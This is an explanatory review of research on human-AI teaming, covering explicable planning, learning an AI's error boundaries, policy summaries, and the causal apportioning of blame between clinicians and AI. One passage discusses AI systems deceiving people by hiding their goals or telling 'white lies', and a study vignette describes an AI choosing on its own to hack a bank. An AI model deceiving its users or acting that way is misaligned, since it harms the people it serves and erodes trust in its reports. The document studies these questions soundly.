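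Participants asked for explanations of balanced plans about as often as for the robot's best plans, since both looked inefficient on their maps. They asked less often about expected plans. Balanced plans therefore shortened the robot's explanations but did little to reduce how often people asked for them. Only 25 cases involved balanced plans, however. Chakraborti and colleagues also acknowledge that they counted only the burden on the robot. A busy commander might need a minute to understand a correction that the robot can send in one radio message.

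The robot can sometimes avoid the message. If the commander sees it open a door they thought was locked, they learn that the door was unlocked. Sreedharan and colleagues' planner can account for what the commander learns by watching and omit the correction.

### Explaining once for many tasks

A correction can remain useful long after the task that prompted it. Suppose the rescue robot has to make the same trip ten times, and each correction costs 4. For a single trip, the expected route was best. Over ten trips, the expected route costs 160, while two corrections followed by ten short trips cost 108. Explaining only after the fifth trip would bring the total to 138. Explaining at the start has the lower total cost if there are at least two trips, and the earlier the robot explains, the more trips it can make by the short route. This assumes that the commander remembers the corrections and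 that the building doesn't change again.

An early explanation need not cover everything. Chakraborti and colleagues imagine a robot whose software update allows complex new manoeuvres. To avoid startling its user, the robot tells them about some of the changes and otherwise behaves as before, so that they can update their model of it gradually.

People may also get used to behaviour that nobody explains. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the expected penalty shrinks by a factor $\gamma$ with each repetition, so $T$ repetitions incur

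$$\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

times the penalty for one. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, ten repetitions count as about 6.5. The rescue robot could then make ten unexplained short trips for a total of about 146, which is less than the 160 for always taking the expected route. But a commander who has stopped being surprised may still have the wrong map, and could rely on it when sending people into the building.

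### Changing the surroundings

A designer can also change the environment so that people expect what the system would do anyway. In an example by Sreedharan and colleagues, a robot waiter can't pass between two restaurant tables. Customers don't know this and wonder why it goes the long way round. Barriers beside the tables would show them that the gap is closed, so they would expect the longer route, which is already the robot's best option.

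The researchers had a program choose which of six places should have barriers, giving 64 possible designs. The program added no barriers when the robot had to serve customers only once, but added two when the robot had to serve them up to ten times. The restaurant pays for a barrier once, while an odd-looking route can surprise customers repeatedly. The researchers chose the costs used in this calculation, and it involved no real customers.

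Such changes can also restrict the system. Sreedharan and colleagues note that a robot locked in a cage would behave exactly as expected and achieve nothing.

A developer could block the coding agent from accessing any file listed in .gitignore. This would make the programmer's belief true without the programmer having to learn anything. But the agent would also lose access to harmless listed files, such as logs it might need to find a bug. The belief would also become false again if the programmer switched to an agent without the block.

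### When expected behaviour misleads

A system that acts as expected can strengthen a false belief. A commander who sees the robot take the long route has another reason to think the short one is blocked, and might keep a rescue team away from it. The explicability score doesn't reflect this harm, because it is highest when nothing the robot does conflicts with the person's model, whether or not that model is correct.

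The same applies to an agent that leaves secrets.json closed without comment. The agent protects the key during that session but gives the programmer no reason to move it, so another agent could still send it to a provider. It would be safer to leave the file closed and tell the programmer that the agent could have opened it. The formula for combining costs would count that message as a cost with no benefit, because the plan already looks normal. To include the benefit, the formula would need another term for the harm that a false belief could do in later tasks.

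A system can also use the same calculations to mislead people deliberately. If it can predict which actions would reveal its goal, it can choose actions that hide it, and Dragan's thesis extends the mathematics of legible motion to deception. Model reconciliation can produce lies if its designers drop the rule that every correction must agree with the system's own model. Sreedharan and colleagues note that hiding a goal can be legitimate, as when a footballer misleads an opponent while signalling to a teammate, and they consider whether a system might tell a white lie to spare someone a long explanation.

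Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, report that participants in one study were generally positive about lying for the greater good, but reluctant when the lie would be discovered. Setting the ethics aside, Sreedharan and colleagues object that the system may have a faulty sensor or have overlooked something, so a lie meant to help the team could harm it, and people may judge that more harshly than an honest mistake.

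## How can people learn where an AI system will succeed and fail?

Many AI systems simply offer an answer, such as a diagnosis, and leave a person to decide whether to use it. That person mainly needs to know when the system makes mistakes. The line between the cases a system gets right and the cases it gets wrong is its error boundary. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, write it as a function:

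$$f(x, h(x)) \in \{\text{right}, \text{wrong}\}$$

Here $x$ is a case and $h(x)$ is the system's answer. The user has their own version of $f$, $m(x')$, which is part of $M_h^R$ and depends only on the features $x'$ that they can see. For example, a doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking their tablets, while the system may have test results that the doctor hasn't read. Where $m$ and $f$ differ, the user accepts bad advice or rejects good advice.

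### Simple and consistent errors

Bansal and colleagues used an online game to study what makes an error boundary easy to learn. An AI called Marvin advised workers as they decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also press a "Compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing. The rule for defects was random, so workers could earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

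In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One worker lost money on a small red circle and learned to override Marvin on small red ones, but then lost more money on small blue ones. The worker took about 45 rounds to realise that colour didn't matter.

Workers earned less when Marvin's errors took two rules to describe (such as "red squares" and "small circles") instead of one. They also earned less when the objects had more visible features, which gave the workers more possible rules to consider.

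The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. When Marvin erred on 70% or 85% of the objects covered by a rule, and on no others, workers still improved with practice. When it erred on 85% of those objects and 15% of the rest, workers barely improved. The payoffs may partly explain this. Accepting advice with an 85% chance of being right earned an average of only one cent ($0.85 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16$), so workers lost little by always pressing Compute.

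Each version had 25 workers, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless ones. This probably also removed some people who had tried to learn the boundary and failed.

People can use what they know about a system's errors to prevent them. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers gave an AI deliberate flaws. One made it stop attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. A player who understood this could lure enemies out of that area to keep the AI attacking. The paper suggests that a simple, consistent AI may be a better teammate than a more capable but less predictable one.

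### Teaching with examples

Marvin's users learned from costly mistakes, which would be unacceptable in a hospital. Researchers have therefore tried onboarding, or teaching people about a system's errors before they use it.

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, assume that people start with a habit about when to use the AI. After seeing an example, they apply its lesson to similar cases and otherwise follow their habit. An algorithm chooses the examples in three steps:

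1. For each case in a practice set, work out whether the person or the AI is likely to do better.
2. Find the example, and the range of similar cases it should cover, that would most reduce the person's errors.
3. Add that example to the lessons and repeat.

This method achieves at least 63% of the largest error reduction possible with the same number of examples, if each lesson holds for every case in its range. The guarantee applies only to people who learn as the model assumes.

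In the experiment, people answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could let a simulated AI answer for them. The AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. In each of nine lessons, participants answered a question, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, compared two contrasting cases, and wrote a rule in their own words. They then answered 15 test questions without seeing the AI's answers. A control group had no lessons but could see the AI's answers.

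With 50 people in each group, the taught group scored 58.2 out of 100 and the control group 57.6, so the lessons produced no clear overall gain. However, the control group had an advantage because it saw the AI's answers. Taught participants did better on questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but worse on those they left to the AI (50.7 against 57.8).

Only 25 of the 50 taught participants wrote accurate rules, which had to name the topics the AI was good or bad at. Those 25 participants scored about nine points higher than the others. Understanding the AI may have helped them, but people who can work out such a rule may also be better at answering questions about a passage.

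### Turning errors into rules

Since many people couldn't work out the rules themselves, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, had a language model write them. Their method has five steps:

1. Record how people answer without the AI and when they choose to use its answer.
2. Turn each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar lists.
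3. Search for groups of similar cases where people would do better by always using the AI's answer or always ignoring it.
4. Show a language model cases from inside and outside each group, and ask it to describe the group.
5. Find cases that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, and ask for a better description.

For example, the language model first described one group of pictures as highways at night in various weather, but left out that the roads were nearly empty. After receiving a picture of a busy city street from outside the group, it added that the highway was uncongested.

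The researchers tested the rules on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an image-recognition system. In the other, they answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, now a very old model. Some participants had lessons, some saw a recommendation beside each relevant case to use or ignore the AI, and some had both.

| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
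|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | **82.6%** | 74.4% |
| People with AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On the traffic-light task, people who had lessons were 82.6% accurate, 5.4 percentage points higher than people who used the AI without extra help. This was the only significant improvement over that group. People who practised on examples without any written rules reached 80.4%, which is close enough to 82.6% that the difference could be due to chance. The benefit may therefore have come more from practice and feedback than from the rules.

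The lessons had no effect on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations already helped people by indicating when its answers were uncertain. The AI was also far more accurate than people working alone, so they had less to gain from overriding it. Every participant had seen a card listing the AI's average accuracy, overall and on certain kinds of case, so even those without lessons knew something about its errors.

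### Warnings at the moment of decision

Lessons require people to remember a rule and recognise when it applies. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) avoided both requirements by putting behaviour descriptions beside the relevant cases. Each description states how a system performs on one kind of case, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

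The study assigned 225 people to one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Within each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and a third saw both the answers and descriptions of the AI's behaviour. Participants judged 30 cases. The simulated AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, but on only 3 of the 10 for which the third group saw a description.

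People who saw the descriptions identified birds and fake reviews more accurately than people without the AI. But they were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answers, so the study doesn't show that the descriptions improved overall accuracy. With about 25 people in each group, it could easily have missed a modest benefit. On the satellite images, where people working alone were already about 90% accurate, neither the AI nor the descriptions made a significant difference overall.

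The descriptions helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers identified these birds less accurately than people working alone, but people who also saw the descriptions did not.

When people had to spot fake reviews, the descriptions did not significantly improve accuracy on the cases they covered. This is surprising because a review was either real or fake, so anyone told that the AI was right only 20% of the time could have reached 80% accuracy by choosing the opposite answer. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know whether to override the AI, even when they knew it was probably wrong.

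### Summaries of what an agent does

An AI agent that plays a game or drives a car makes thousands of decisions, most of them routine. Researchers call the agent's rule for choosing actions its policy. A policy summary shows people a few selected moments of the agent's behavior.

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm selects moments when a bad choice would be costly. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives its formula for the importance of a situation $s$:

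$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward expected if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose a warehouse robot is on an open floor, where its expected reward is 50 for turning left and 49 for turning right. The importance of this state is the difference, 1. At the top of a staircase, the expected reward is 50 for turning back and −50 for going forward, so the importance is 100.

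The algorithm runs the agent in a simulator and keeps clips of the most important situations, including what happened just before and after. When the summary is full, a new clip replaces the least important one if it is more important. This could produce several nearly identical clips, so another version compares each new clip with the most similar one in the summary and keeps the more important of the two.

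Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, found that people judged agents' abilities better from these summaries than from simpler ones. Adding variety helped further.

However, a strong agent and a weak one can look alike in such a summary because, as *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out, they may act similarly in the most important situations and differ elsewhere. The agent's own estimates also determine which situations count as important. A robot that has never learned that stairs are dangerous may expect similar rewards from every action there, so the summary could leave out the situation most likely to end in an accident.

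### When a better system makes the pair worse

An update can change which cases an AI system gets wrong while its user still relies on what they learned from the old version. In a hypothetical example, a system is right on 80 of 100 cases and its user has learned to correct the other 20, so together they get all 100 right. A new version is right on 90 cases, including the 20 that the old version got wrong, but it fails on 10 that the old version got right. A user who relies on it as before accepts those 10 errors, so together they now get 90 right.

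Compatibility is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version got right}} = \frac{70}{80} = 87.5\%$$

Until the user's habits change, the pair's score depends on the new version's compatibility, not its overall accuracy. The 20 newly correct answers don't raise the pair's score because the user was already correcting those cases. A different update that kept all 80 correct answers and added only five would be less accurate on its own, at 85, but the pair would still score 100.

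Bansal and colleagues report that incompatible updates hurt teams in their earlier experiments, even when the new system was more accurate. Developers can add a training penalty for errors that the old version didn't make, though this usually lowers accuracy somewhat. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts this penalty to individual users, but the benefits varied widely between users.

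Developers can also tell users what has changed. In the invented example, a user who learned the new boundary would score 100 again and have only 10 cases to correct.

### Are language models too irregular to teach?

Marvin did one task, and its errors followed one or two rules. A general-purpose language model answers questions about almost anything, and its errors may be too scattered for people to learn.

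Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested this objection on several older models. They grouped questions by subject or skill, and calculated two figures for each group:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{errors in the group}}{\text{all errors}} \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{errors in the group}}{\text{right answers in the group}}$$

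A group of questions counted as worth teaching if the model got at least a third of them wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5).

| Model and questions | Groups worth teaching | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions in mathematics | 5 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, exam questions in health | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o, school mathematics | 1 | 11.2% |

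The models' errors formed patterns that people could learn. But for GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, the only group worth teaching contained about a ninth of its errors. If improving models mostly removes large groups of errors, the remaining errors may be harder to teach, though these results are too few to establish a trend.

A user who stops using a model for a whole group also loses its right answers. At an error ratio of 0.5, the user gives up two right answers for every error avoided. Stopping makes sense if the user has another good source, or if an error does more than twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

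Someone also has to find the patterns, and find them again when the model changes. Stringham and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could recover patterns they had already found. When they simply showed GPT-4o the failed questions and asked what they had in common, its descriptions often scored close to 4 out of 5 for accuracy. Descriptions from the method used in the traffic-light study never scored above 3.25. Descriptions that score 3 often leave out important details, so poor lessons may have contributed to the earlier failure on exam questions.

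How researchers measured success may also have contributed. Someone can learn that a model is probably wrong about a question and still not know the right answer. Stringham and colleagues therefore reused the earlier exam questions and descriptions, but asked 20 people only whether they would use the AI for each question. After the lessons, 18 of them were better at predicting when it would fail.

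Every participant took the lessons and saw the same questions before and after them, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. On questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy at anticipating failures fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied descriptions that didn't fit. Lessons can therefore cause new mistakes about when to use a model.

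People can learn to predict an AI system's errors even when those errors don't resemble human ones. People aren't confused that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* distinguishes how well a tool's errors match people's expectations from how clearly people can see the pattern. In the paper's bidding experiment, people relied on an AI tool about as much after errors on easy tasks as after errors on hard ones. But the tool always failed on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams it had to draw, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to an irregular pattern.

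*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, also finds meaningful patterns across failures. But a pattern that helps researchers may not help a user who has to recognise it in a question before seeing the answer.

For chatbots, whether an answer succeeds can also depend on the user. *MonitrLLM* (2026) examined 194 conversations alongside users' notes about the outcome, and identified failures in 45. Recognizing most of these failures required reading the notes as well as the conversation, because an answer could look plausible but miss what the user wanted or be impossible for the user to check. No rule based only on the question could predict such failures. But in 10 of the 45, repeated attempts never produced a usable answer, and users can notice this sign of trouble without being taught to.

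Some limits of language-model systems follow simple rules because ordinary software sets them. A coding agent's tools and settings determine which files it can open, so one sentence could have corrected the programmer's belief about .gitignore. There is no such rule for which programs the agent will get wrong.

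## How much did each party contribute to a joint outcome?

Someone who knows where an AI system tends to fail may still need to work out, after a bad result, how much each party's actions mattered. The usual starting point is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if one action had been different and everything else the same. This is difficult when a person and an AI system take turns, because changing one action also changes what both do next.

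*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) analyses the treatment of a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. A simulated clinician accepts the recommendation or replaces it. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital sooner.

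In this case the treatment failed. At step 10, the AI recommended antibiotics with ventilation, and the clinician accepted. If the clinician had overridden the AI and given antibiotics with vasopressors, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of succeeding.

### Replaying the case

The figure of 82% comes from a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise stands for chance and anything else the model leaves out. For the patient's state $S$, the AI's recommendation $A$ and the clinician's decision $H$, the equations have the form

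$$A_t = f_A(S_t, U^A_t), \quad H_t = f_H(S_t, A_t, U^H_t), \quad S_{t+1} = f_S(S_t, A_t, H_t, U^S_{t+1})$$

where each $U$ is a noise term. Computing a counterfactual takes three steps:

1. Infer from the record which noise values could have produced it.
2. Change the action at step 10.
3. Replay the case with the same noise, letting the patient, the clinician and the AI all respond to the change.

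The record rarely determines the noise exactly, so Triantafyllou and colleagues sample 100 possibilities for each estimate and average the results. The real treatment failed, which counts as 0, so the total effect of the override is 0.82.

Because the counterfactual keeps the same noise, it estimates how this one patient would have responded to vasopressors, rather than predicting how patients in this condition usually do on them. The record of how the patient responded to other treatments is evidence for that estimate.

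### The patient's condition and the later decisions

Vasopressors could have helped in two ways, by improving the patient's condition directly and by leading the clinician and the AI to choose different treatments afterwards. These effects can be separated by simulating a third version of events, one that nobody would try on a real patient. The patient still gets ventilation at step 10, but the clinician and the AI then act as they would have acted after vasopressors.

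| Treatment at step 10 | Later actions by clinician and AI | Likelihood of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | As they really were | 0 |
| Ventilation | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.374 |
| Vasopressors | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.82 |

The first two rows differ only in the later actions, so 0.374 (45.6%) of the effect comes from how both parties would have acted. The last two rows differ only in the treatment at step 10, so the other 0.446 (54.4%) comes from the change in the patient's state.

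The paper's theorem states this relationship for any action:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{agent-specific effect} - \text{reverse state-specific effect}$$

$$0.82 = 0.374 - (-0.446)$$

The agent-specific effect is the part of the effect that passes only through later actions. The reverse state-specific effect is the change in outcome from restoring the original treatment while keeping the new later actions. It is negative here because restoring the original treatment lowers the chance of success.

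The total effect of changing the treatment is not always the sum of the agent-specific effect and the effect of changing the treatment while keeping the later actions as they really were. Suppose a patient recovers only if the clinician starts a drug now and lowers the dose later. Either change alone achieves nothing, so both effects are zero, but the two changes together save the patient.

In this example, the theorem attributes the whole benefit to the patient's state. One could equally change the treatment first and the later actions second, which would attribute the whole benefit to the later actions. The figures of 45.6% and 54.4% therefore depend partly on the order of the calculation.

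Triantafyllou and colleagues also asked which moments in the patient's illness mattered most. In this case, knowing what the patient's state would have been at step 13 would remove almost all the uncertainty about the effect that passed through it. When they repeated the analysis for 437 other actions, usually only a few states were important.

### Dividing the later decisions between clinician and AI

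An agent-specific effect can also be calculated for one party at a time, by changing that party's later actions and keeping the other's as recorded. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Agent-Specific Effects* because an AI's recommendation can matter for a misleading reason. If a patient would have recovered had the AI recommended a different treatment, that treatment may be better, or the clinician might have rejected it and chosen something else. In their simulations, even when the clinician trusted the AI fairly strongly, close to 40% of the AI actions with a total effect above 0.8 had an effect above 0.75 through the clinician's later actions.

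The two parties' separate effects usually don't add up to their combined effect. The 2024 paper therefore uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each party adds over every order in which one could include them. For the clinician, this is

$$\phi_{\text{clinician}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ASE}(\text{clinician}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\text{ASE}(\text{both}) - \text{ASE}(\text{AI})]$$

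where ASE is the agent-specific effect. Suppose that changing only the clinician's later actions gives a 0.10 chance of success, and changing only the AI's gives 0.16. These two numbers are invented, but they lead to the same split as in the paper.

| Order | Clinician adds | AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician first | 0.10 | 0.274 |
| AI first | 0.214 | 0.16 |
| Average | **0.157** | **0.217** |

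As shares of the total effect of 0.82, the clinician's later actions account for 19.1% and the AI's for 26.5%.

The Shapley value is the only scoring rule that meets these four conditions: the scores add up to the combined effect, a party that adds nothing gets zero, parties that add the same amount get the same score, and a party's score depends only on what it adds and never falls when it adds more. Someone who rejects one of these conditions could reasonably divide the effect differently.

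These percentages describe how one alternative action would have worked, not shares of the failure itself. Across 600 failed treatments, the researchers found 8,728 alternative actions with an effect of at least 0.8, or more than 14 per patient. Many changes could have saved the same patient, and their effects add up to far more than 100%. The decomposition also leaves out the AI's recommendation at step 10, which came before the clinician's decision. An investigator would have to change that recommendation in a separate calculation.

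### When one party only gives instructions

The 2024 paper also tests the method on a game in which a language model, Llama 2, tells two software agents which coloured objects to fetch and where to deliver them. Some squares on the way have a penalty, which is smaller if the agent is carrying an object of the same colour as the square.

Both agents originally delivered pink objects. The researchers then made the second agent disobey and pick up a green one. The language model responded by sending that agent to the green delivery point. In the paper's replay, the team's score rose from 183.2 to 199.0.

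As with the drug and the dose, the two changes helped only in combination. Taking the pink object along the green route loses 30 to 50 points per penalty square, compared with only 5 to 15 for the green object. Taking the green object along the pink route also incurs a large penalty.

The Shapley value attributed the whole agent-specific effect to the second agent. The first agent got zero because it behaved the same either way. The language model also got zero, even though it had chosen the new destination. It can't move anything in the game, so changing its instructions has no effect if the second agent's moves stay fixed.

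In another test, the researchers changed the language model's original instruction so that it told the second agent to fetch the green object. The total effect was the same, but this time all of it passed through the second agent's response.

A medical chatbot is in much the same position as this language model, because it can affect a patient's health only through what people do. By the same reasoning, its later replies would score zero and the person's actions would get the whole score, even if those replies were terrible. To find out what the advice contributed, an analyst has to change the advice and see how the person would have responded.

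### From contribution to responsibility

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that their method could refine judgements of blame. A clinician should be able to foresee how a treatment affects a patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI will respond to it. If the 26.5% that passes through the AI's later actions is left out, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10. This calculation relies on a judgement about what the clinician should have foreseen, which the causal model can't provide. It also leaves open who, if anyone, is to blame for the rest.

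A small causal share can also be a sign of carelessness. In the simulations, the clinician's share of the effect fell to zero as they came to trust the AI completely. But many people would blame a clinician for approving every recommendation without thinking. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines how agents should act if they know how responsibility will be assigned. Clinicians who knew that their blame depended on their causal share would have a reason to stop overriding the AI.

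Other definitions of responsibility lead to different answers. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) counts someone as responsible only if they had an action guaranteed to prevent the outcome, whatever everyone else did. The override had only an 82% chance of success, so it would not make the clinician responsible. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) measures the share of the outcome that comes uniquely from the human, which is hard to interpret when all the human's information comes through the system.

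In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) also take into account what each party could have been expected to know. They start by comparing two ways of working, such as a human with an AI ($a$) and a human alone ($a'$). The blameworthiness of choosing $a$ is the resulting increase in the probability of an error:

$$\delta(a, a') = \max\{0,\; P(\text{error} \mid a) - P(\text{error} \mid a')\}$$

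They allow a discount if $a$ is cheaper. For individual errors, they ask whether the human would have made the same mistake alone and whether the AI had asked for help.

One example uses a collection of 5,863 chest X-rays. An AI looks for pneumonia. If it is confident, it makes the decision by itself, and otherwise it passes the image to a doctor. The system made 158 errors.

| Would the doctor alone have made the error? | Did the AI ask for help? | Errors | Who is responsible |
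|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 73 | The AI and whoever designed its rule for asking |
| Yes | No | 83 | The AI and whoever designed its rule for asking |
| Yes | Yes | 2 | The doctor |

For the 83 errors in the second row, responsibility differs from causal contribution. Asking for help would not have prevented them, because the doctor would have been wrong too. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI and its designers responsible, since an AI should always consider that asking might help. They therefore assign 156 of the 158 errors to the AI's side, while counting only what would have changed the outcome would assign it 73.

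The "doctor" in this example was a stronger neural network. A real doctor might be swayed by the AI's opinion, which would make it harder to say what they would have decided alone. The result also depends on how readily the AI refers images to the doctor. If it referred every image, the doctor would be responsible for every error, even on images that nobody could have read correctly. Qi and colleagues leave sequences of decisions, such as the sepsis treatment, to future research.

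### How people assign cause

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) studied how ordinary people judge such cases. In five online experiments, people in the UK and US read a fictional report about a bank hack that followed an exchange between a user and an AI. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the losses. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party.

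In the second experiment, about 160 people read one of three versions. The table gives average ratings.

| What the AI decided | AI: cause | User: cause | AI: blame | User: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only how to carry out a hack that the user ordered | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| To hack the bank, after the user asked it to make money | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| To seek money and to hack the bank | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

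Averaged over all three versions, people rated the AI as more of a cause than the user (73 against 60) but not significantly more to blame (65 against 62). The blame ratings were close because people blamed the user far more when the user ordered the hack and the AI more when the AI chose to hack, and these differences nearly cancelled out. The averages therefore don't mean that people see AI systems as causes but don't blame them.

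People's ratings of cause also didn't simply follow their counterfactual judgements. When the user ordered the hack, people thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely without the user (24) or without the AI (22), but they still rated the user 20 points higher than the AI as a cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest this was because people saw the AI as having little freedom to refuse.

The third experiment reversed the roles, with an AI telling a human to make money. A human who then chose to hack the bank got an average blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same choice.

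The last two experiments added more parties. In one, the AI again chose to hack the bank, and its developer had failed to test its security properly. People rated the developer at 82 as a cause, the AI at 73 and the user at 38, down from 51 when the story had no developer. In the new story, the user had also left the AI unsupervised, which one might expect to raise the user's rating.

In the other version, the report described the AI as a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user's rating as a cause fell to 25, although people could have rated every party highly. People rated the language model 69 and the tool 78, so they saw the language model as a substantial cause even though it acted only through the tool.

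Shapley values can also depend on how an analyst counts the parties. If an outcome requires changes by both a clinician and an AI, each gets half the credit. If the analyst instead counts the AI as two components, each of which is necessary and can affect the patient directly, the clinician's share falls to a third.

In a study of semi-autonomous driving, people's judgements of responsibility likewise depended on several considerations: how unexpected an action was, what would have happened otherwise and how much each party actually contributed (Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, 2024, *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*).

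Carro and Lagnado think such intuitions matter in law because judgements about legal causation often rely on common sense. However, all their experiments used versions of one story, and participants knew exactly what each party had decided, which may be the main dispute in a real court case.

### Assumptions that data cannot confirm

Suppose two treatments each save half of all patients, and someone receives the first and dies. The second would also have failed if both treatments work for the same people, but it would have saved this patient if each works for exactly the people the other fails. Even a perfect randomised trial could not distinguish these possibilities, because each treatment would save half its patients either way.

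Triantafyllou and colleagues settle such questions by assuming *noise monotonicity*. They rank the possible outcomes and assume that better luck never leads to a lower-ranked outcome, whichever action someone takes. In the game with coloured objects, the second agent lost 25 points on each pink square, the worst of three equally likely penalties. Under the assumption, an agent carrying the wrong object would also have received the worst of its three possible penalties, a loss of 70 points. The researchers designed the game to satisfy this assumption, but nobody knows whether it holds for patients. In the example of the two treatments, if survival is ranked above death, the assumption would imply that the second treatment would not have saved the patient.

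For the sepsis simulation, the researchers knew how likely each change in the patient was but not the underlying causal model, so they had to choose the rankings themselves. Their average results were similar with five other sets of rankings, chosen at random, which supports the overall pattern but doesn't establish the 82% for one patient. In a test with known answers from their 2023 paper, using the wrong ranking could cause large errors.

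An investigator can sometimes avoid this assumption by giving a range. If the first treatment saves 50% of patients and the second saves 80%, the second would have saved at least 60% of the patients who die after the first, and perhaps all of them. Triantafyllou and colleagues mention such bounds as an alternative, though the parts may then not add up exactly to the whole.

The method also needs a model of how the person would have responded to events that never happened. The simulated clinician had learned its treatments from the simulator's true probabilities, and the researchers set how often it overrode the AI. Small errors in such a model may be tolerable, since the estimates in the same 2023 test stayed fairly accurate when the assumed probability that an agent would act at random was off by up to five percentage points.

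With real doctors, the errors could be much larger. A doctor may override an AI because the patient looks worse than the chart suggests. That unrecorded fact affects both the decision and the outcome, which breaks the method's assumption that the noise terms are independent.

### What a real log could support

A hospital log of the sepsis case would show what the AI recommended, what the clinician did and what happened to the patient. If the hospital kept that version of the AI, investigators could run it on altered patient records to see what it would have recommended. They couldn't rerun the clinician's decision this way, so they would have to estimate from other cases how the clinician would have responded.

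Investigators might be able to estimate a range for the patient's chance of survival on vasopressors if they had many similar cases and good records of why doctors chose each treatment. A precise split of contributions, such as 45.6% and 54.4%, would also require assumptions about luck and the clinician's later decisions. Investigators should report how the split changes under other plausible assumptions.

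We can be more confident about the software's contribution to the key leak. If the log shows that the agent sent the key to the provider by opening secrets.json, a setting that blocked the file would have prevented that transmission. It is much less certain that a warning about .gitignore would have led the programmer to move the key. Researchers could warn a random half of a group of programmers and count how many in each half moved their keys, but this would measure only the average effect of a warning, and this programmer might have ignored it.

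## How are explanations of human-AI interaction tested?

Researchers mostly test an explanation by checking whether someone who has seen it can predict what the system will do, whether that person relies on the system appropriately, or whether the person and the system do better together. The same explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another.

In an invented example, an AI labels invoices as genuine or fraudulent, and a clerk makes the final decision. Out of 100 test invoices, the AI alone labels 80 correctly and the clerk alone labels 70 correctly. Explanation A describes the AI's rule, which is to flag large invoices from new suppliers. Explanation B is a warning that the AI is often wrong about invoices in foreign currencies.

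| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk predicts the AI's answer (of 100 new invoices) | 60 | **85** | 61 |
| Clerk accepts the AI's right answers (of 80) | 70 | 75 | **77** |
| Clerk rejects the AI's wrong answers (of 20) | 6 | 1 | **7** |
| Final decisions that are right (of 100) | 76 | 76 | **84** |

With explanation A, the clerk predicts the AI much better. But the rule sounds sensible, so the clerk also accepts 19 of the AI's 20 mistakes, and the final decisions are no better than before. Explanation B hardly improves prediction, so a researcher who tested only prediction would choose A, even though with B the clerk and the AI together do better than either alone.

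### Predicting the system

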